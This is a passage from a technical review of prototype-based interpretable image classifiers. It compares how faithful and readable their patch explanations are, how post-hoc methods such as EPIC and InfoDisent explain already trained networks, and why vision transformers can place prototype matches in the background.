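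Baniecki and Biecek chose the car patches whose vectors lay closest to the original prototypes, so the network may be making nearly the same comparisons as before, with different pictures attached. That would explain why the accuracy survives. But if a belly and a headlight can have such similar vectors, a picture of a belly does not tell the reader that the prototype stands for a belly. It might stand for something pale and rounded. The car patch also has the same guarantee as the bird patch, since its vector is exactly the one that the network compares with the new image. Projection therefore guarantees where the picture came from, but not that people will understand what it represents.

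A better defence rests on the refitted last layer. Similarities to 2,000 car patches may hold enough information about a bird for a newly fitted layer to identify the species, even if no single car patch corresponds to any part of a bird, just as a ship can work out its position from its distances to enough landmarks, whatever they are. In a cruder version of the experiment, Baniecki and Biecek assigned the car photographs to bird species at random and used them for the projection step during training. Accuracy was between 68.6% and 77.1%, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species. High accuracy after refitting is therefore weak evidence that the network sees a bird's eye and a headlight as the same thing. Replacing the prototypes with random vectors and refitting the last layer would show how much the choice of patches matters.

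The experiment also required full access to the network and deliberately absurd pictures. An honest developer would project the prototypes onto photographs of the right species, and a user would probably notice a car in an explanation about birds. Patches from unfamiliar birds would be much harder to notice. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable, not interpretable, but a test of one design can't justify so general a conclusion. Their result does show that a prototype may not mean what its picture suggests, even when the network is accurate and the projection is correct.

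PIP-Net has no stored vectors to overwrite, so Baniecki and Biecek regard it as safe from this manipulation. The protection is limited, because PIP-Net's pictures only illustrate its channels, and anyone could swap them for patches from another dataset without changing any predictions. Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who controls a prototype network's training can hide a trigger in it that changes the network's answer while the explanation still looks plausible.

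### Captions for colour, shape and texture

If a patch could stand for a belly or for something pale and rounded, a caption could say which property matters. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, generate such captions automatically by changing one property of a photograph at a time and measuring how much the similarity score falls. They consider five properties:

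- For hue, they shift every colour, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
- For saturation, they blend the photograph with a greyscale copy.
- For contrast, they blend it with a uniform grey.
- For shape, they bend it along a wave.
- For texture, they smooth away fine detail with a filter that removes noise.

The importance of a property for one match is the original similarity minus the similarity after the change, measured at the same grid position. To describe a prototype in general, they average this difference over all the training images:

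importance = Σ_x s(x) · (s(x) − s′(x)) / Σ_x s(x)

Here s(x) is the prototype's similarity to image x, and s′(x) is its similarity after the change. Weighting by s(x) gives little influence to photographs that don't contain the prototype, where altering the image would make no difference. Nauta and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the five changes so that each moved the latent features by the same average amount. Otherwise, a property could seem important just because they had changed it more.

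When the method was applied to a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone, hue, shape and texture varied widely in importance from one prototype to another, while saturation and contrast usually had only a moderate effect. Many captions agreed with what a person would guess, but some did not. One prototype shows red webbed feet, and a user who relied on the picture alone would think the webbing mattered most. The caption gives hue as the main property, and the most similar test photographs from other species also show red feet. Another prototype shows a red eye, and the same user would think the colour mattered, but hue has little importance for it. The similar test photographs show light and dark stripes around the eye.

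Such captions can't be checked against a correct answer, because asking people what they find important would measure human perception, not the network's. Nauta and colleagues instead compared the captions' scores for training and test photographs and concluded that the scores did not differ significantly. However, they report extremely small p-values, which would indicate a difference in an ordinary t-test. The examples from test photographs are more convincing, but there are few of them.

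The captions also cover only the listed properties. Compression isn't one of them, so a caption could not have included the cause of the failure that Hoffmann and colleagues produced. The changes also overlap, since smoothing the texture can blur the outline of a shape. The captions are themselves post-hoc explanations, whereas LucidPPN builds part of this idea into the network, though only for colour.

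### Does a prototype stay on the same body part?

A prototype is hard to interpret if it matches a bird's head in one photograph and the feet in the next. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) check for this problem using the 15 body parts marked in the bird dataset. For each prototype, they take the test photographs of its species and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels, about a tenth of a standard 224 by 224 image, on the best match in each. They record which marked parts fall inside the box and compute two scores from these records.

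**Consistency** is the percentage of prototypes whose box contains the same body part in at least 80% of the photographs.

**Stability** measures how often the box contains the same parts after random noise is added to the photograph. Each prototype's score is the percentage of photographs in which the parts are exactly the same, and the network's score is the average over all prototypes.

The results with a ResNet-34 backbone were as follows:

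| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' own design | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0% |

Across five backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1 to 31.6, so at least two thirds of its prototypes did not consistently match the same part. A few well-chosen examples in a paper can hide this. One prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo matched the head almost every time, while another matched the wing, belly or feet in different images.

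Huang and colleagues improved the scores in three steps. They first changed ProtoPNet's similarity measure and discouraged prototypes of the same species from resembling each other, which raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9. They then computed each species' score from its own prototypes only, which raised consistency to 67.5. Only the last three points came from the third step, a loss that makes the last feature map preserve the spatial pattern of an early layer, where each position still depends on a small area of the image.

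In these experiments, networks with higher scores were generally also more accurate, and Huang and colleagues concluded that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. Later evidence suggests that the link is weak. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) describe a network that, like PIP-Net, uses channels as prototypes, but assigns each class a fixed set of channels in advance. When they removed two components that make the channels compete and tie each one to a single place, consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. Accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, so someone checking accuracy alone would hardly have noticed that the explanations had become worse.

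Carretero and colleagues also compare OPAL with earlier designs:

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

The comparison mixes backbones, since Huang and colleagues obtained ProtoPNet's figures with ResNet-152, while OPAL uses the newer ConvNeXt-tiny. The two highest-scoring methods also have advantages in training, which Carretero and colleagues suggest as possible reasons for their high scores. LucidPPN trains on body-part outlines supplied by another model, and PIP-Net trains on altered copies of each photograph, which is close to what the stability score tests.

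Both scores depend only on where the match falls in the test photographs, not on a person's judgement or the picture a person would see. A prototype whose picture showed a car headlight would get a perfect score for consistency if it always landed on the bird's eye. The scores also don't show whether a prototype that stays on the feet responds to their colour or their webbing, and they don't test whether a prototype took part in the decision. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024), which adds prototypes to a network after training, reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points above earlier built-in designs on four backbones, and stability 11 to 23.7 points above them on a partly different set of four.

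### Comparing the pictures themselves

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) compares the new image directly with the prototypes' pictures, using LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures designed to match human judgements of visual similarity. By these measures, the prototypes it selects are on average 17.06% closer to the new image, over five datasets, than those of the best earlier design in the comparison. The paper says that human judges would have been ideal but were not feasible, and it calls the two measures imperfect substitutes. Both rely on the features of other neural networks, so they may share some of the blind spots they are supposed to detect.

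Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) argue in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that automatic measures are useful but cannot replace human judges. They also distinguish whether people can recognise what a prototype shows from whether the matched region of the new image shows the same thing. A single score can conflate the two. For example, people may easily recognise a beak in a prototype that the network matches to a foot.

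The network's idea of similarity can still differ from a person's. *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers, gives an example of ProtoTree assigning similarities of 0.960 to 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, to pairs of patches that may look quite different to people. It also describes attempts to train on human feedback. In one, a second model learns which prototypes people prefer, and its ratings guide the selection and retraining of the prototypes. This works only if people can tell what they are rating, which is difficult when a prototype stands for two things at once.

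*Personalized Interpretability* presents a method for splitting such mixed prototypes. In one case, a prototype that matched both a bird's head and its wing was split into one for each. For ten prototypes that the method selected, splitting raised the average share of patches showing the same body part from 84% to 90%, with no loss of accuracy.

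## Can patch explanations be added to a network that is already trained?

All the designs above train the backbone at some stage, so they don't help someone who wants to keep a classifier already in use. Methods for trained networks either train a new classification head on the existing backbone, or leave every prediction unchanged and rewrite the last layer's arithmetic in a form people can read.

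### What an ordinary head compares

An ordinary head computes each logit as a weighted sum of channel averages, without using any stored patch. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, point out that the same formula can still be read as a comparison. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order doesn't matter:

logit_c = Σ_k A_{ck} · v_k = (1/HW) · Σ_{h,w} (A_c · Z[h, w])

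A_c is the list of weights for class c, and A_c · Z[h, w] is the dot product of those weights with the latent patch at grid position (h, w). The network can therefore be read as comparing every latent patch with one reference vector per class and averaging the results.

These reference vectors make poor prototypes. Each one represents a whole class, so it cannot separate a bird's head from its wing. It also lies far from the data. For a ResNet-34 trained on birds, Boubekki and Clemmensen found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 (an angle of about 59 degrees) between a class's weight vector and the averaged features of its images. For the centre of the class's features, the similarity is 0.93. Training only requires the weight vector to give its own class a higher score than the others, not to be close to the features of real images.

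The other candidates are the channels, which PIP-Net uses as prototypes. An ordinary network's channels contribute to its logits, but they are entangled, meaning that one visual feature spreads over several channels and one channel responds to several features. Borycki and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-18 and a photograph of a blue jay, where the training images that most strongly activate the network's important channels seem to have nothing in common.

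As Chen and colleagues warn, patches found by searching a trained network play no part in its computation. For instance, if a channel responds to both red throats and wire fences, the search might return five patches showing fences for a bird that the network recognised by its throat.

### Training a new head on a frozen backbone

InfoDisent, which Struski and colleagues published in 2024, leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and replaces the head. The new head works as follows:

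1. Multiply every latent patch by the same orthogonal matrix U. This is a rotation, so it preserves all lengths and angles, but each new channel is a mixture of the old ones.
2. For each new channel, find the highest positive value and the most negative value on the grid, and add the two. All other positions drop out.
3. Compute each logit as a weighted sum of these results, with no negative weights.

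An optimiser learns U and the weights together by minimising the usual cross-entropy. During training, the Gumbel-Softmax function selects the grid positions, as it selects prototypes in ProtoPool. The second step favours readable channels, although no term in the objective rewards them directly. Each channel can pass on only two of its values, so a rotation that concentrates useful information in those two improves the predictions.

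A channel can lower a class's logit even though the weights are nonnegative, so Struski and colleagues are not quite right that these weights permit only positive reasoning. If a channel's highest value is 2 and its lowest is −5, the head receives −3, which lowers the logit of every class that gives the channel any weight. The explanation displays only the positive peaks, so a reader would not see this evidence.

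The drop in accuracy on ImageNet depends heavily on the backbone. The figures for the four convolutional networks come from Borycki and colleagues, and those for the three transformers from Struski and colleagues.

| Backbone | Original head | InfoDisent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 64.1% | −9.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 67.8% | −13.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 66.6% | −7.8 |
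| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.4% | 82.8% | −1.6 |
| Swin-S | 83.4% | 81.4% | −2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 79.2% | −1.9 |
| MaxViT | 83.4% | 83.3% | −0.1 |

With ResNet-50, the new head makes about 6,500 more mistakes than the original network on the 50,000 validation images, so their predictions must differ on at least 13% of them. InfoDisent's explanations therefore describe the new classifier, and anyone who wants to rely on them has to use it in place of the old one.

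On the smaller datasets, the new head reduces accuracy only slightly or not at all. Struski and colleagues first trained ordinary networks on each dataset and then replaced their heads. On full bird photographs, accuracy rose with all three backbones they tried, for example from 76.0% to 78.3% with ResNet-34. On dogs, it fell by less than a percentage point.

ProtoQuant, the 2026 design by Janusz and colleagues, reaches 77.9% on ImageNet with a frozen ResNet-50, about three points below the original network. InfoDisent's large loss with the same backbone therefore doesn't mean that the frozen features are unsuitable for prototypes. Like InfoDisent, ProtoQuant keeps only the best grid position for each prototype, so discarding the other positions can't fully explain InfoDisent's loss. The number of prototypes is a likely factor. InfoDisent can have only as many as the backbone has channels,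 2,048 for ResNet-50, while Janusz and colleagues recommend about ten per class, or 10,000 for ImageNet.

ProtoQuant learns its list of reference vectors, called a codebook, without class labels. Training repeatedly matches each latent patch with the reference vector at the smallest angle to it and moves that vector closer to the patch. A new head in the style of PIP-Net then learns which reference vectors count towards which class.

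Boubekki and Clemmensen tried an even simpler head. They sort the latent patches of each bird species into ten clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, and use the cluster centres as prototypes. Each latent patch of a new photograph then votes for the species whose cluster centre is nearest. This gave 75.2% accuracy, against 79.1% for the original network and 66.4% for a ProtoPNet that they trained themselves. The ProtoPNet figure is far below the 79.2% that Chen and colleagues reported with the same backbone on cropped photographs, so it is a poor basis for comparing the two designs. The comparison with the original network is more useful, because it shows that frozen features can support a classifier that actually compares patches, with a loss of about four points in accuracy.

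### How short can the explanation be?

Frozen features also make it harder to keep an explanation short enough to read. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) examines InfoDisent's decision on one ImageNet photograph, with a SwinV2-S transformer as the backbone. All 768 channels were active, 747 of them only weakly. The four strongest supplied 30% of the class score, so showing patches for only those four would leave out most of the evidence.

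ProtoQuant has the same problem. With a ConvNeXt-tiny backbone, it reached 87.8% accuracy on birds when every class could use the whole codebook. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten highest-weighted prototypes for each class, accuracy fell to 67.2%. They conclude that in a frozen feature space, the information needed to tell classes apart is spread over many prototypes. Further training of the pruned model raised accuracy to 86.1%.

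SIDE, which extends InfoDisent, shortens the explanations while keeping the backbone frozen. It first adds a layer that expands the feature map to more channels, so the number of prototypes no longer depends on the backbone. It then deletes all but about ten connections per class on average and retrains the rest. The network also computes each class's probability separately, instead of using a softmax, which forces the probabilities to sum to one.

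| Head on SwinV2-S, ImageNet | Accuracy | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | – |
| InfoDisent | 81.4% | 768 |
| SIDE, about ten connections per class | 82.6% | 8.6 |
| SIDE, about seven connections per class | 81.6% | 6.9 |

These results are strong evidence that prototype explanations don't need a specially trained backbone. SIDE gives short explanations for a thousand varied classes, with a loss of less than one point. But it needs the full labelled dataset and four stages of training, which Dubovik and colleagues list as its main limitation. Deleting connections without retraining caused a steep drop in accuracy.

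Short explanations don't help if their prototypes are hard to interpret. Janusz and colleagues measured how consistently a prototype's patches show the same marked body part of a bird, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original PIP-Net scored 0.93 on test photographs. A version with the standard 7 by 7 grid and all but the last stage of its backbone frozen scored 0.34. ProtoQuant scored 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46. The modified PIP-Net had a coarser grid as well as a mostly frozen backbone, so its lower score can't be attributed to freezing alone. The result does suggest that much of PIP-Net's clarity comes from changes to the backbone.

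A network already trained to classify may not be the best backbone to freeze. *DisParQ* (2026) notes that ProtoQuant trains the backbone on the target dataset with class labels before freezing it. On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with hand-marked object parts, this training raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the features from 85.2% to 89.1%. It also made the features worse at separating parts, so the overlap between ProtoQuant's prototypes and the marked parts fell from 33.7% to 9.3%.

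This favours backbones trained on unlabelled images. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) uses the vision transformer DINOv3, which was trained this way, and builds its prototypes directly from the frozen features. Each prototype is a set of vectors that together can cover an irregular shape such as a curved horn. The paper argues that keeping the features frozen prevents overfitting on small wildlife datasets. However, this approach creates a new classifier and does not explain an existing one.

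### Rotating the channels without changing the answer

EPIC, which Borycki and colleagues published in 2025, explains the original classifier itself. It also applies a matrix U to every latent patch, but cancels the effect in the head, so the logits stay the same. U can therefore be chosen purely for readability.

The measure of readability is purity. For an image I and a channel k, EPIC finds the grid position where channel k is highest and takes the latent patch p at that position. Then

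purity(I, k) = p_k / ‖p‖

where p_k is the value in channel k and ‖p‖ is the length of the whole vector. A purity of 1 means that every other channel is zero at that position. A small example with two channels shows how a rotation can raise purity without affecting the logit. Suppose that a latent patch is (3, 3) and that the weights for some class are (2, 1).

| | Original channels | After a 45° rotation |
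|---|---|---|
| Latent patch | (3, 3) | (4.243, 0) |
| Purity of the first channel | 3 / 4.243 = 0.707 | 1 |
| Class weights | (2, 1) | (2.121, −0.707) |
| Contribution to the logit | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

The original network spreads this evidence over two channels. The rotation puts it in a single channel, and the adjusted weights give the same total.

The adjustment works for any matrix U that has an inverse. If A is the matrix of the original head's weights, EPIC replaces it with A′ = AU⁻¹. The average of the rotated latent patches equals the rotated average, so

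A′ · average(U·Z) = AU⁻¹ · U · average(Z) = A · average(Z)

and the logits are the same as before. The accuracy tables agree with the proof, with one exception. For DenseNet-121 on dogs, Borycki and colleagues list 75.4% for EPIC and 84.1% for the original network. This is almost certainly a misprint, because 75.4% is also the figure for ProtoPNet in the same column, and a later paper by the same group gives 84.1% for EPIC.

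Training changes only U, and it goes as follows:

1. For each channel, find the 100 training images in which the channel's values add up to the highest total over the grid.
2. Adjust U to raise the channel's purity in those images.
3. After every two passes, search for the images again, because changing U also changes which images activate a channel most.
4. Reduce the number of images per channel steadily, until five remain after 20 passes.

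This procedure doesn't use the class labels. On ImageNet it takes up to 16 hours on a single graphics card for the larger networks, and the time depends mostly on the number of images to search. To explain a prediction, EPIC multiplies each channel's average by its weight for the predicted class. It picks the channels with the largest products and shows about five training images for each, with a box around the matching region.

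The same rotation can make other patches less pure. A second latent patch, (3, 0), has a purity of 1 in the original channels, but the rotation turns it into (2.121, −2.121) and its purity falls to 0.707. The two features are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can align both with perpendicular axes, and making one pure leaves the other mixed. Borycki and colleagues also allow invertible matrices that are not rotations, and one of these could make both patches pure. Even then, there can be no more pure directions than channels, and ResNet-34 has only 512 channels for the thousand ImageNet classes.

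### What unchanged predictions leave open

EPIC guarantees that the logits stay exactly the same, but not that the explanations are good. Any invertible matrix leaves the logits unchanged, including a random one or the identity matrix, which keeps the original channels that made no sense for the blue jay. In the example, 6 + 3 and 9 + 0 both correctly account for the same logit. The network's predictions are no basis for choosing between them, so the case for EPIC's channels has to rest on their purity.

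If U is a rotation, high purity means that the backbone itself represents the displayed patches as similar. When two latent patches both have purity π in the same channel, their cosine similarity is at least 2π² − 1. This minimum is about 0.8 for a purity of 0.95, but with a purity of 0.707 the two vectors could be perpendicular. The bound doesn't hold for matrices that are not rotations, because they change the angles between patches.

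EPIC raises purity only in the training images that activate each channel most, which number five per channel by the end. A new photograph may activate the channel through a latent patch that is much less pure. The reader would then see five clear pictures of one feature as the explanation for a mixture of several. Even perfect purity shows only that the network treats the patches as alike. The experiments with compressed photographs and car parts showed that a person may not see the same similarity.

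Chen and colleagues' warning therefore still applies in part, because the channel takes part in the computation but the pictures only illustrate it, as in PIP-Net. Janusz and colleagues make the same complaint about EPIC and InfoDisent, saying that their prototypes may not correspond to any real training patch.

ProtoPNet's score comes from a single grid position, so drawing one box makes some sense. EPIC has to use the average over the grid because its proof depends on averaging. If a channel has the value 10 at one of 49 positions and 1 at all the others, the peak supplies only 10 of the 58 units in the total, or 17%, and a box around it leaves out the rest. The search for training images also ranks them by their total over the grid, so a faint texture that covers the whole photograph can outrank a small, sharp match.

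The last step in a ResNet sets negative features to zero, but a rotation can create new negative features, as it did for the patch (3, 0). This patch contributes 6 to the logit in the original channels. After the rotation, the first channel contributes 2.121 × 2.121 = 4.5, and the second contributes (−0.707) × (−2.121) = 1.5. The 1.5 is evidence for the class, but it can never appear in the explanation because EPIC sets negative averages to zero before it ranks the channels. Borycki and colleagues also define negative prototypes, but concentrate on the positive ones.

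EPIC requires average pooling followed by a single linear layer. The proof fails with maximum pooling. For a grid with just two latent patches, (3, 0) and (0, 3), the highest values per channel are (3, 3), but rotating the patches first, taking the highest values and then rotating back can give (0, 3). Networks with several layers after the grid don't qualify either, including the standard versions of the VGG networks that ProtoPNet used as backbones. Many popular classifiers still qualify, including ResNet, DenseNet and Swin transformers.

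The FunnyBirds benchmark provides direct evidence on whether EPIC's explanations identify the cause of a prediction. It consists of computer-generated birds from which researchers can remove a beak, a wing or another part and see how the prediction changes. On the benchmark's combined score, EPIC equalled the best of the methods that Borycki and colleagues compared on a ResNet-50. This is stronger evidence than the unchanged accuracy, because an arbitrary choice of channels should score badly on FunnyBirds. But the birds are simple and have only five kinds of part, so a good score does not guarantee that the explanations will be right for photographs of real birds, let alone for ImageNet.

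### An earlier method with the same guarantee

Borycki and colleagues call EPIC the first method to use prototype-based reasoning without retraining the model or changing its design. A year earlier, *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) described a method that adds prototypes to a trained network without changing its logits. Tan and colleagues also called their method the first of its kind, and the EPIC paper does not cite it.

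Tan and colleagues start from the class weight vectors that Boubekki and Clemmensen later found to be such poor prototypes. They split each one into a few parts:

1. Take the latent patches from a class's training images, and find a small number of patterns that can be added together to approximate them. The technique, nonnegative matrix factorisation, allows no subtraction, and this tends to produce patterns that correspond to parts of the object.
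2. Scale the patterns so that their sum comes as close as possible to the class's weight vector.
3. Divide whatever is left over among the patterns, so that the sum is exact.

The logit is then the sum of one contribution per prototype. Three prototypes for a bird species typically correspond to the head, the belly and the wing. A set of ten also includes the throat and the tail.

Each contribution is the average of a heat map over the grid, so the full heat map accounts for the whole contribution. In this respect, the method is more faithful than EPIC's boxes or a ProtoPNet heat map, which colours regions that had no effect on the score.

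The third step is the weak point. Tan and colleagues compared a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet before and after they shared out the remainder.

| Prototypes per class | Accuracy with the patterns only | Accuracy with the remainder added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.4% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 28.4% | 75.1% |

The readable patterns alone identify few of the classes. Most of the information that distinguishes a thousand classes is in the remainder, which did not come from a search for object parts. Tan and colleagues try to limit this problem by dividing the remainder among the patterns so that each share has a heat map similar to that of the pattern it joins. This works well for location. With five or ten prototypes per class on birds, the refined prototypes stayed on the same body part more consistently than the original patterns did. But a heat map on the bird's head doesn't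 show what the network responds to there, and the part of the prototype that separates one species from another may not be what the picture suggests.

For a rough comparison, Tan and colleagues also ran the published code of four built-in designs on ImageNet with a ResNet-34. ProtoPNet reached 65.5% accuracy and Deformable ProtoPNet 63.4%, about ten and twelve points below the original network. TesNet and ProtoPool ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Struski and colleagues were therefore wrong to write, a few months later, that earlier prototype networks had no results on ImageNet. Tan and colleagues changed little beyond the number of classes and prototypes, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

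EPIC's claim to be first is therefore wrong as stated, but the two methods differ. Tan and colleagues give each class its own prototypes, so ImageNet needs 3,000 even at three per class. All classes share EPIC's channels, so a person can study them once and recognise them in later explanations. EPIC also optimises the purity of its prototypes directly, without class labels. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that if the trained network doesn't represent a part distinctly, no later analysis of its features can recover it, and this limit applies equally to EPIC.

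### Pictures from a generator, and labels for every pixel

Borycki and colleagues criticise built-in designs because nobody can add them to an existing model without the original training data. EPIC itself needs a large set of suitable images, both to train U and to illustrate the channels. A successor, *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It keeps the rotation and the purity measure but gets its images from FLUX, a text-to-image model.

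ProDG first generates images from the class names and assigns each channel the name whose images have the highest purity in it. It then alternates between adjusting the rotation and adjusting the text input to FLUX, both to raise the purity of the generated images. Two penalties keep the text input close to real words and the images different from one another. The logits stay unchanged for the same reason as in EPIC.

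The drawback is that the explanation no longer shows anything the network was trained on. A generated picture is weaker evidence than a training photograph because it shows only something that FLUX can draw and that activates the channel. If the network had learned to rely on compression artefacts or the marks of a particular scanner, FLUX might never draw them, and the picture for that channel would not reveal the problem. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that ProDG may fail for concepts unfamiliar to the generator, and that specialised fields would need their own generator. This weakens their case for using it in medicine, where they expect original data to be hardest to obtain.

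The rotation also works for networks that label every pixel of an image, a task called semantic segmentation. *PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) applies it to DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network. The network's last layer is linear and works on each grid position separately, without pooling, so the cancellation is exact at every position. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, the average overlap between predicted and true regions stays at 85.7%. ProtoSeg, a segmentation network with built-in prototypes, reaches 72.0%, compared with 77.7% for the ordinary network it builds on.

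The purity loss in PiPS rewards each channel for concentrating its activity in a small area of the image, which is different from EPIC's purity. Several channels can peak at the same place and still have a low loss, even though the latent patch there would be a mixture of channels. The displayed patches may therefore be compact and well placed without each representing a single visual feature.

InfoDisent, SIDE, EPIC, ProtoQuant, ProDG and PiPS make up most of this work. All six have authors at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and several people worked on more than one of them. Anyone can check the proofs that the network's output is unchanged, and Tan and colleagues in Hong Kong independently reached an equivalent result. But the evidence that the resulting channels are readable depends much more on chosen examples and on tests the developers ran.

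## Why do vision transformers break the link between a patch and a prototype?

Some prototype heads reduce a frozen vision transformer's accuracy by only a point or two, but their boxes may still be in the wrong place. A patch explanation is reliable only if the vector at each grid position describes the part of the photograph at that position, and nothing in the design of a transformer guarantees this.

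### How tokens exchange information

A typical vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a vector, called a patch token. It adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't belong to any square. The original design, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), computes the class scores from the class token alone.

Every layer updates all 197 tokens by self-attention. For each pair of tokens i and j, the network computes a weight A_ij, which sets how much of token j goes into token i. The weights for each token i add up to one. In simplified form, the update is

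new x_i = x_i + Σ_j A_ij · (x_j W)

where W is a learned matrix. Real networks run several such sums side by side and then process each token separately. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions, so its reach grows layer by layer, but self-attention can reach the whole image in the first layer.

Suppose the token over a bird is (1, 0), the token over the sky is (0, 1), and the bird prototype is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the sky token and the prototype is 0. If the sky token's attention weights are 70% on the bird and 30% on itself, and W leaves the vectors unchanged, the sky token becomes (0, 1) + (0.7, 0.3) = (0.7, 1.3) after one layer. Its similarity to the bird prototype rises to 0.47.

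ProtoPNet's training does little to prevent this. The network keeps only the best match for each prototype, and the cluster cost requires only that some latent patch lie close to a prototype of the correct class. If a token over the sky carries enough information about the bird, it can be the best match and satisfy the cluster cost just as well as a token over the bird's head.

### How much location survives

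Many transformers mix their tokens less thoroughly than this. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, examined ViT-B/16, a standard model with twelve layers. One feature in the fifth layer responded to the gravel in a photograph but not to the lizard on it. They found that the tokens stayed local in this way until the last layer, which mixed them. When they applied the class token's classifier to single patch tokens from the last layer, it was right for 75.75% of ImageNet photographs on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token itself. The classifier could therefore identify the main object from most of these patch tokens, regardless of their position in the photograph.

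An earlier study, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), reached a different conclusion about the last layers. It found that single patch tokens were poor at classification when the network had a class token, probably because they remained local. When the network averaged its patch tokens instead, single tokens classified well and were less tied to their own locations. This matters because people usually adapt ProtoPNet to transformers by removing the class token and classifying with the patch tokens.

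The class token creates another problem for explaining a transformer already in use. The class scores don't depend on the final patch tokens, so EPIC can't rotate their channels and cancel the rotation in the head. For ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 that had been fine-tuned to average its patch tokens. It reached 80.7% on ImageNet, against 81.1% for the class-token version, and ProtoQuant then reached 80.1%. The loss is small, but the explanation no longer applies to the original classifier.

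More recent work suggests that whether a token represents the image content at its own location depends on how the transformer was trained. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) applied the classifiers of many pretrained transformers to their patch tokens. For each image, it checked whether the tokens over the object scored higher for the correct class than those over the background.

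| Backbone | Images in which the object scores higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| DeiT-Base | 92.2% |
| DeiT-Small | 1.4% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 4.1% |
| DINOv2-Base | 94.4% |
| DINOv2-Large | 63.5% |

In the two small DeiT models, the evidence for the object is almost always stronger in the background than on the object, yet the models still classify well. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a simple one-layer transformer can carry out the best possible rule for a toy task in infinitely many ways, some with the evidence on the object and some with it on the background. A classification loss alone does not favor solutions that put the evidence on the object.

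### High similarities in the background

*ProtoPFormer*, by Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), is the best-known report of this problem in prototype networks. When they put ProtoPNet on transformer backbones, its prototypes often matched the background, and the areas of high similarity were scattered in fragments across the image. They call this prototype distraction. In one photograph of a red-winged blackbird, for example, two prototypes responded strongly to the bird's surroundings.

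Xue and colleagues write that ProtoPNet and its variants perform notably worse on transformers than on convolutional networks. Their own results, on full bird photographs and averaged over six runs, are less uniform:

| Network | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | CaiT-XXS-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 80.6% | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| TesNet | 77.7% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
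| Deformable ProtoPNet | 75.8% | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| ProtoTree | 68.5% | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 82.3% | 84.9% | 84.8% |

ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the ordinary transformer, while ProtoTree is 12 to 14 points less accurate. The table has no convolutional networks, but we can compare roughly with earlier results. On full photographs, ProtoPNet was nearly four points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart with ResNet-34, but matches it with DeiT-Small. Deformable ProtoPNet was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart with ResNet-34, but is almost five points less accurate with DeiT-Small.

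Xue and colleagues also used a reduced ProtoPNet in this comparison, without the cluster cost, the separation cost or projection, because removing them raised accuracy on transformers. Those steps tie a prototype to real patches, so removing them may have contributed to the distraction. The backbones may have contributed too, since two of the three are the small DeiT models in which Schaffer and colleagues later found the evidence in the background. Xue and colleagues support their claim of distraction with example heat maps, but do not count how many prototypes it affects.

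### Masking the background

Xue and colleagues' ProtoPFormer has two branches. The global branch compares the class token with prototypes of the whole bird, and the local branch compares the patch tokens with prototypes of parts. Each bird species has ten prototypes of each kind, and the final logit is a weighted sum of the two branches' logits.

The global branch also determines which patch tokens the local branch searches. Multiplying the attention weights of successive layers gives an estimate of how much each patch token has influenced the class token. ProtoPFormer keeps the 81 most influential of the 196 patch tokens for birds and dogs, and 121 for cars, which fill more of the picture. It excludes the other tokens from matching and stops them from passing information on in the last layer, where Ghiasi and colleagues found that most of the mixing happens.

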